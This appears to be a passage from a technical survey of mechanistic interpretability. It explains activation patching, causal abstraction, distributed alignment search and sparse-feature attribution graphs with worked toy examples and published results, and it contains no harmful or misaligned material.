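Suppose a network has to choose a verb after "Today the key" or "Yesterday the keys". Let $n$ be the noun's number (+1 for singular, −1 for plural) and $t$ the tense (+1 for present, −1 for past). Two neurons hold

$$(h_1, h_2) = (n + t,\; n - t),$$

and the later layers recover $n$ and $t$ from them to pick the verb. The base input, "Today the key", has $n = t = 1$ and the state $(2, 0)$. The source input, "Yesterday the keys", has $n = t = -1$ and the state $(-2, 0)$.

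| Taken from the source | New state | $n$ | $t$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | "is" |
| Neuron 1 | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 | "were" |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | "is" |
| Number direction | (0, −2) | −1 | 1 | "are" |

Patching neuron 1 changes both variables, while patching neuron 2 changes neither, although neuron 2 depends on number as much as neuron 1 does. To change number alone, we replace the part of the state along $(1, 1)$ and keep the part along $(1, -1)$, which carries tense. Only this swap explains why the model wrote "is" rather than "are".

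Single-neuron patching fails even with a better-matched source. "Today the keys" differs from the base only in number, and its state is $(0, -2)$. Copying neuron 1 from it gives $(0, 0)$ and copying neuron 2 gives $(2, -2)$, but no input produces either state. Copying both neurons gives the plural state, but copying a whole state always reproduces the source, so it can't show how the state is organised.

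Two variables fit into two neurons without interference because $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose three features, each on or off, add the directions

$$(1, 0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

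to two neurons. Later units read a feature by taking the dot product of the state with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If one feature is on, it reads 1 and the others read 0. If two are on, each reads only 1/2. The scheme therefore works well only when features are seldom on together.

The same interference affects interventions. When the first two features are on, removing everything along the first direction leaves the second feature with a readout of 3/4, whereas its readout would be 1 if it were on alone. Sparse features are meant to describe layers of this kind, while the methods below look for directions that carry one chosen variable.

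### When a network implements an algorithm

Saying that a direction carries number means that it plays the role a variable called "number" would play in some simpler algorithm. *Causal abstraction* makes this claim precise by treating the network as a low-level causal model and the algorithm as a high-level one. The abstraction holds if the two models respond alike to corresponding interventions.

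Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with the toy network from the first section. The algorithm takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first pair and the second pair stand in the same relation:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Engineers call the equality test on two bits XNOR. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 1) give $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$.

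In the network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ compare $x_1$ with $x_2$, as before, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ compare $x_3$ with $x_4$ in the same way. Write $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that $p$ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and likewise $q$ for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

$$\max(0,\, p - q), \qquad \max(0,\, q - p), \qquad p, \qquad q,$$

and the output unit combines these four with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

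$$y = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big).$$

$y$ is 0.01 if exactly one pair is unequal and 0 otherwise, so we read $y \le 0$ as "same relation" and $y > 0$ as "different relation".

An *alignment* specifies which units correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate the units' values into the variable's value. Here $B_1$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. The state (0, 0) translates to $B_1 = 1$, and the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) to $B_1 = 0$. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

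Let $\tau$ be the function that translates all the network's values into values of the algorithm, and $\omega$ the function that translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. $\mathcal{L}_i$ stands for all the values in the network after the intervention, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ for all the values in the algorithm after the matching one. In the words of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), intervening on the network and then abstracting should agree with abstracting first and then intervening on the algorithm.

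The interventions are usually interchange interventions, the swaps between inputs also called activation patching. Here the experimenter performs each swap twice, once in the network and once in the algorithm. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the algorithm, giving $B_1$ its source value changes it from 1 to 0 while $B_2$ stays at 1, so the answer changes from "same" to "different". In the network, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source makes $p = 1$ while $q$ stays at 0, so $y$ rises from 0 to 0.01 and the answer also changes from "same" to "different".

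Swapping only $h_1$ would be a mistake. Suppose the base's first pair is (1, 0), with $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the source's is (0, 1), with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$. Both pairs are unequal, so exchanging the relation should change nothing. But copying only $h_1$ from the source gives $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, which the later layers process as an equal pair. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that any reversible change of coordinates within a block, such as $(h_1, h_2)$, preserves every abstraction built on whole blocks, provided the alignment changes with it. They also prove that any change that mixes blocks, other than a reordering of the coordinates, destroys at least one of these abstractions. They conclude that complete blocks, not the coordinates inside them, are the stable units of intervention.

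Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into blocks, and merging values. In the toy network, merging values treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "unequal". The two states are like the genotypes BB and Bb, which both give a guinea pig a black coat. Contrasting (1, 0) with (0, 0) explains the network's answer, but contrasting it with (0, 1) does not. Merging values therefore partly determines which replacement values to consider.

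### Scoring an imperfect match

The equation holds exactly for hand-built networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked all the swaps in code for a larger version of the toy network, where each object can be one of three shapes. The 81 inputs give 6,561 base–source pairs for each of the two variables, and 531,441 combinations when each variable takes its value from its own source.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer. If $D$ is a set of pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and $\mathcal{N}(b, s)$ and $\mathcal{A}(b, s)$ are the answers of the network and the algorithm after the swap, then

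$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \big[\,\mathcal{N}(b, s) = \mathcal{A}(b, s)\,\big].$$

An IIA of 0.5 can mean complete failure. In the XNOR task, a random base and source differ in $B_1$ half the time, and swapping $B_1$ changes the algorithm's answer only in those cases. If a network solves the task, swapping activations that don't affect its output leaves its answer unchanged, which is correct for the other half of the pairs. A useful report of IIA therefore includes this baseline.

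IIA is also an estimate, since nobody can test every pair of inputs to a language model. With 100 random swaps and a score of 0.90, the standard error is 3 percentage points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses how to evaluate causal claims validly when the experimenter chooses tests adaptively and may stop at any time.

### Distributed alignment search

Swapping neurons, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes, implicitly assumes that each variable of the algorithm sits in a particular set of them. A small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows how this assumption can lead to a false negative. A network computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if

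$$h_1 + h_2 - 1.8 > 0.$$

The network gets all four inputs right. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, giving the first variable its source value should make the answer "true". But copying $h_1$ changes it only from −0.34 to 0.60, and the total is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the answer is still "false". If we first rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one input and every swap gives the expected answer, so the network does implement the algorithm, but in rotated coordinates.

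Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by training. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and source, and $R$ an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and may reflect) the space without stretching it. We divide the rotated coordinates into a subspace $Y_1$ for the variable and a subspace $Y_0$ for everything else. The altered state is

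$$\hat h = R^{-1}\Big(\text{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \text{Proj}_{Y_1}(R\,h_s)\Big),$$

where $\text{Proj}_Y$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $Y$. In the number-and-tense example, $R$ turns the base state $(2, 0)$ into $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and the source state into $(-\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$. Taking the first coordinate from the source gives $(-\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, and rotating back gives $(0, -2)$, as in the table. With several variables, each gets its own subspace and can have its own source.

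The training loss is

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_R(b, s),\; \mathcal{A}(b, s)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer after a swap using $R$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ and leaves the network's weights frozen. In Grant and colleagues' more general description, $R$ can be any learnable invertible function, and $Y_0$ holds the activity that doesn't matter to the algorithm. They call $R$ an alignment function, also known as an alignment map.

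A researcher has to supply three things before training starts:

- an algorithm, with its variables and the answers it gives after each swap
- a place in the network, meaning a layer and usually a token position
- the number of coordinates in the variable's subspace

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies DAS as a "what-then-where" method. DAS starts with a proposed computation and looks for where the network performs it, whereas a circuit search usually starts by finding important components and then interprets them.

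### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a version of the XNOR task with arbitrary objects. The input is four objects $w, x, y, z$, each a random vector, and the network must output whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. Psychologists have long used this task to study reasoning about relations. A three-layer network learned the task perfectly and also solved it for objects outside its training data.

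The network might compute both equality relations, compute only the left one as a separate step, or carry the identity of the first object forward and leave all comparisons to the end. All three hypotheses give the right answers, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them, but swaps can. The table gives IIA in the first layer. "Brute force" is a search over groups of neurons, and "nearest neurons" is the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation.

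| Hypothesised variables | DAS | Brute force | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The DAS figures are the best over several layer widths, several subspace sizes and three random starts, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the swaps used for training. The figures are therefore somewhat optimistic, but that alone can't explain the large gap between the first and last rows, since the figures in the last row were selected and measured the same way. For both relations, the best score fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, presumably because those layers had already combined the two comparisons.

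They then tested whether the subspace for "left pair equal" held the relation itself or only the two objects. They learned a second rotation inside that subspace to look for the identity of the first object. It reached only 0.51, so the network had evidently stored an abstract relation.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with the language model BERT, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a search inside that subspace for the identity of a word also succeeded, with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace held both words, so swapping them together also swapped the relation between them. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed it at that layer.

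### From small networks to language models

The first application to a large general-purpose model came in 2023. A layer of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model of that year, has 4,096 numbers per token, and trying every subspace size was impractical. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size learnable too. In their Boundless DAS, the rotated coordinate $k$ comes from the source to the degree

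$$M_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned boundaries. As $\beta$ shrinks during training, $M_k$ approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them.

Alpaca had to answer "yes" if an amount lay between two prices and "no" otherwise, and was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms and used random rotations to measure how well an untrained alignment scores.

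| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary checks clearly did better. Each took up only 5% to 10% of the representation, and the alignments held in new settings. An alignment trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another. The two-variable alignment scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the prompt, and also when the answers were "True" and "False".

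These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the original scores. On a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, Boundless DAS still scored 0.69 at one position, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, that alignment scored 0. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in small random networks, where IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A large enough layer has so many directions that some will move the output in the right way by chance.

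On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues compare this with a task accuracy of 0, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The correct baseline is the share of cases where the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer, which may be well above 0. In those cases, a swap that has no effect would still match the algorithm, because it leaves the wrong answer in place and there are only two possible answers. The pattern of scores across layers and positions is better evidence that the mechanism was the same, since it correlated at 0.84 with the original pattern.

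### What has changed since

Researchers still use DAS, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies it to the mechanism behind language models' use of pronouns. The main change is that a high score now justifies less confidence. *Perturbation* (2026) lists several recent challenges to the method's faithfulness. Its central objection is that DAS trains on the same measure researchers use to judge it, so the method may recover the researcher's hypothesis instead of the model's representation.

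It also cites 2024 tests by Arora and colleagues, who added control tasks to check how far a method can produce effects where no relevant mechanism should exist. After this correction, DAS was on average less selective than methods that don't train on the effect, including one that simply takes the difference between two groups' average activations. This is a serious objection to comparing raw scores between methods, but it has less force against results such as Alpaca's, where the alignment also held when the task changed.

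With those cautions, a high IIA on new swaps is good evidence that the chosen subspace can control the answer in the way the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". For example, in their table, the algorithm with one boundary variable and the algorithm with two both scored well, and the first is a coarser description of the same computation.

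A low IIA is harder to interpret. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but tested with the wrong layer, position or subspace size. Training may also have stopped at a poor rotation. Network mistakes that the algorithm doesn't reproduce normally lower the score too.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear negative result from using Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, in two checkpoints of a language model. Each pair of problems differed in the incoming carry, and their correct answers differed in just one digit. Swapping the candidate subspace's activations between them counted as a success only if the model then wrote the exact answer that the other carry would give, so a swap with no effect would score 0, not 0.5. The success rates were 1.6% and 12.5% on held-out problems, and only 3.1%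 and 9.4% on the tuning problems, so the search failed even on the problems it was tuned on. The result counts against a carry variable that occupies one linear subspace at the chosen place. The models might still handle carries elsewhere, in several places at once, or in a form that no rotation can isolate.

### Are the variables linear?

Nearly all of this work assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the hypothesis that a network represents a variable as a direction or a flat subspace, so that a linear transformation is enough to isolate it. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and truthfulness that make this assumption. One reason to expect linear variables is that an MLP neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a linear variable directly. The success of these studies is evidence that many variables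 are linear, but we can't use a method that looks only for linear variables to find out how many others it misses.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position. A simplified version has two positions and two symbols. Let $f$ be +1 or −1 for the first symbol and $s$ the same for the second, and suppose the network stores both on one line:

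$$h = f + 0.1\,s.$$

The four sequences give 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. We can recover the first symbol from the sign of $h$ and the second from what remains after subtracting $f$. But $h$ is one-dimensional, so it has no smaller subspace to swap. Exchanging $h$ therefore always exchanges both symbols, and DAS would not find a separate variable for either.

There is less evidence of non-linear representations in language models. Li and colleagues (2023) found a non-linear representation of the board in a GPT model trained on the game Othello, but Geiger, Harding and Icard point to later work by Nanda and colleagues that disputes this. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model realises a causal variable non-linearly. They cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found features in such models that are linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional,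 as when a variable behaves like an angle and needs two coordinates. DAS can handle such a variable if the subspace is large enough, but a search for single directions would break it up.

Allowing non-linear alignment maps would cover the onion case, but it also makes abstraction easier to achieve. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with the same inputs as the XNOR algorithm, in which one unit computes $D_1 = [A_1 = A_2]$ and another computes the final answer $D_2$ directly from all four inputs. No unit compares $A_3$ with $A_4$, but the variable $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$ always equals the result of that comparison. The translation from $(D_1, D_2)$ to $(D_1, B_2)$ is reversible, and under it the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. However, to set $B_2$ to 1, an experimenter has to set $D_2$ to whatever value $D_1$ has, which is a strange thing to count as setting one variable.

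Whether the circuit compares the second pair therefore depends on which translations we allow. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on how the choice of alignments can weaken what we can conclude from a successful abstraction. Another response, in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), is to define a stricter relation in which each mechanism of the algorithm, and not only its response to interventions, corresponds to a definite arrangement of mechanisms in the network. The paper leaves open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

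## Sparse features as causes

Distributed alignment search can only find a variable that the researcher has already proposed. With sparse features, a separate network first learns a large set of directions from ordinary text. The researcher then measures which ones affect the output, and finally works out what they stand for. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier fine-grained methods because they "demand that researchers begin with the answer", and offer sparse features as a way to find mechanisms nobody expected.

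### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

The directions $v_i$ form the dictionary. The number $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, says how strongly feature $i$ is active on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the features miss. Training adjusts the dictionary, and the encoder that computes the $f_i$, to minimise

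$$\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards leaving features off. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, which allows for superposition.

These features are convenient causal units because the activation is a sum, so an experimenter can change one term and then run the rest of the network. People can also often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But the training loss doesn't measure whether a direction affects the output, so evidence of that has to come from interventions.

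### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature and error term at each token position as a node that could be patched. In their example, the base input is "The teacher", the source input is "The teachers", and the output measure is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They estimated each node's indirect effect with integrated gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and then did the same for the connections between nodes. When there was no source input, they compared each activation with zero.

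Making the error term a node keeps the account exact, because the features and the error always add up to the original activation. Rewriting the network this way changes nothing until someone intervenes. The error node's indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour depends on the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. In these autoencoders the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, but their share of the effect on the output can be larger. Suppose a state is $(3, 1)$, the only feature lies along $(1, 0)$, and the later layers compute $x_1 + 2x_2$. The error $(0, 1)$ has a tenth of the state's squared length but contributes 2 of the 5 units of output.

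On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. The score was

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the output measure with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, $m(M)$ is its value in the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ its value with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison with neurons isn't fair, because an error node is a whole vector. When they removed the error nodes of the residual stream from the circuits, performance dropped severely. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

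The opposite test, ablation, favours the features more clearly. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed agreement even with every error term left in place, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. The features were therefore necessary for agreement, but not sufficient without the error terms.

A circuit small enough to read explains much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit that scored 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause, which is where the information about the subject's number moves.

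They also used features to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. This is good evidence that the feature labels were useful guides to what the features did, since nothing in the training data separated gender from profession.

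### From states to computations

An autoencoder describes a network's state but not how the network computed it. A feature in one layer can affect a feature in a later layer through the MLPs between them, and its effect through each MLP depends on that MLP's other inputs. A transcoder removes this difficulty by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

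$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. If $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, the training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

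where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ collects everything feature $i$ writes to any layer. The tanh function levels off at 1, so no feature costs more than $\lambda$ however active it is.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. With the largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. This match rate is impressive for such a drastic substitution, but on the other half of the prompts, an explanation based on the replacement would be for a token the original did not choose.

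### Building an attribution graph

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt, and an attribution graph from that:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Run the original model on the prompt and substitute the active transcoder features for its MLP neurons.
2. **Add the errors.** Give each layer a constant equal to what the transcoder missed there, so that every activation and logit matches the original exactly.
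3. **Freeze.** Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.
4. **Compute the edges.** With those parts frozen, active features affect one another linearly. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the linear routes between them. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.
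5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. **Intervene.** Change the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

An edge is a direct effect, and its contrast is with zero. It says how much less input the target would get directly if the source were silent. Pruning also needs the indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and collect the results in a matrix $A$. The strengths of all paths are then

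$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the values are absolute, two paths that cancel exactly both count as influential. Influence scores therefore help in choosing which features to test, but they don't estimate the results of those tests.

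### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answers "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and the word "capital" promotes features for saying a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features. The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

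Inhibiting the "Dallas" group in the original model weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the "California" features. They then activated those features on the original prompt while inhibiting the "Texas" features, and the model output "Sacramento". This result supplies all four terms of a contrastive claim: representing Texas rather than California made the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Swaps to places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

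None of this measures how much the answer normally depends on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut. The inhibition tests also set features to negative multiples of their activations, although feature activations are never negative in an ordinary run. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need such values to change the output, and suspect that their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. Some of the agreement with the graph is also guaranteed, because the experimenter fixes the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer must match the graph's predictions. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

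A replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind adds some independent support. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model, also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features on a similar prompt, again alongside a shortcut.

#### What the errors hide

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. It defines replacement as the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through non-error nodes.

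Suppose a feature supplies three quarters of the influence on the output, the prompt supplies three quarters of the influence on that feature, and errors supply the rest in both cases. Completeness is 0.75, but replacement is only $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.56$. Replacement is the stricter score because errors accumulate along a path.

In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues call representative, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph's completeness score was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence came from errors. That share may be higher in the Dallas graph, because the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

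Sometimes error nodes make up most of the relevant part of a graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes.

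### What the graph is about

A graph that traces back from the logit of "Austin" explains why that logit was high, but not why "Austin" beat a particular rival. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" illustrates this difference. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports, while the other starts at "Michael Jordan", promotes basketball and suppresses football.

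As with the two heads in the verb example, a path can add a lot to one logit and nothing to the difference between two logits. If the sport path raises "basketball" and "football" equally, a graph for the "basketball" logit may still rank that path first, although only the Jordan path explains why the model chose "basketball" rather than "football". Because the edges are linear, subtracting the direct edges into "football" from those into "basketball" gives the correct edges for the difference. The influence scores and the pruning then have to be redone, since the sport path may drop out. Some studies instead trace several outputs at once. *CodeCircuit* (2026) targets up to ten candidates for the next token, aiming to cover 95% of the probability, which is closer to asking why the model favoured these tokens over the rest of its vocabulary.

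A single-prompt graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain the model's choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in either. This comparison applies Lipton's condition and requires a second input.

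#### Aiming at a concept

The target can also be something inside the model. Mueller had already searched for the circuit behind an internal feature, and *DifFRACT* (2026) builds graphs for single features in image generators. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe for a concept such as toxicity and trace back from its score $\theta^{\top} x$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction. A model can represent a quoted message as toxic even when its next word is a harmless "removed", and a graph for "removed" may not show how that representation arose.

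They built both kinds of graph for the same prompts, then removed the features that appeared in only one.

| Model and concept | Score, intact | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without logit-only features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% | 101.82 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% | 41.84 | 100% |
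| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms encode the concept and produce the output. The toxicity results fit this conclusion well, at least for the features found in only one of the two graphs. But removing the shared features in Gemma lowered the toxicity score by 66.02 and changed the next token on 38% of prompts. For truthfulness, the separation is weak in Gemma, and removing the probe-only features in Llama had no measurable effect.

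The researcher also adds the probe from outside the model, so removing features can lower the probe's score without changing the next word. In that case, the removed features may matter for later words, or the model may not use them at all. A concept-targeted graph explains why a concept can be read from the activations but, like an ordinary probe, doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

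### Why the model attended there

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did, which is sometimes what needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Its attribution graph attributes this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph attributes the answer "B" to the letter B in option (B). Ameisen and colleagues admit that graphs like these are "essentially useless".

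A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, provided most of the missing piece. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the states at the position that attends and the position it attends to. Writing both states as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs,

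$$\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

plus terms for the constants and errors. They also work out how much each head contributes to each edge, so that they know which heads to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues negatively steered the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these features entered the heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

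The method gives a good answer to the objection in principle, but it leaves gaps in practice. Because it uses autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. It also explains attention scores, while the attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare. Why a head attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" is another contrastive question, and somebody still has to look for the answer by hand. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

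### Splitting, merging and retraining

A larger dictionary often has narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

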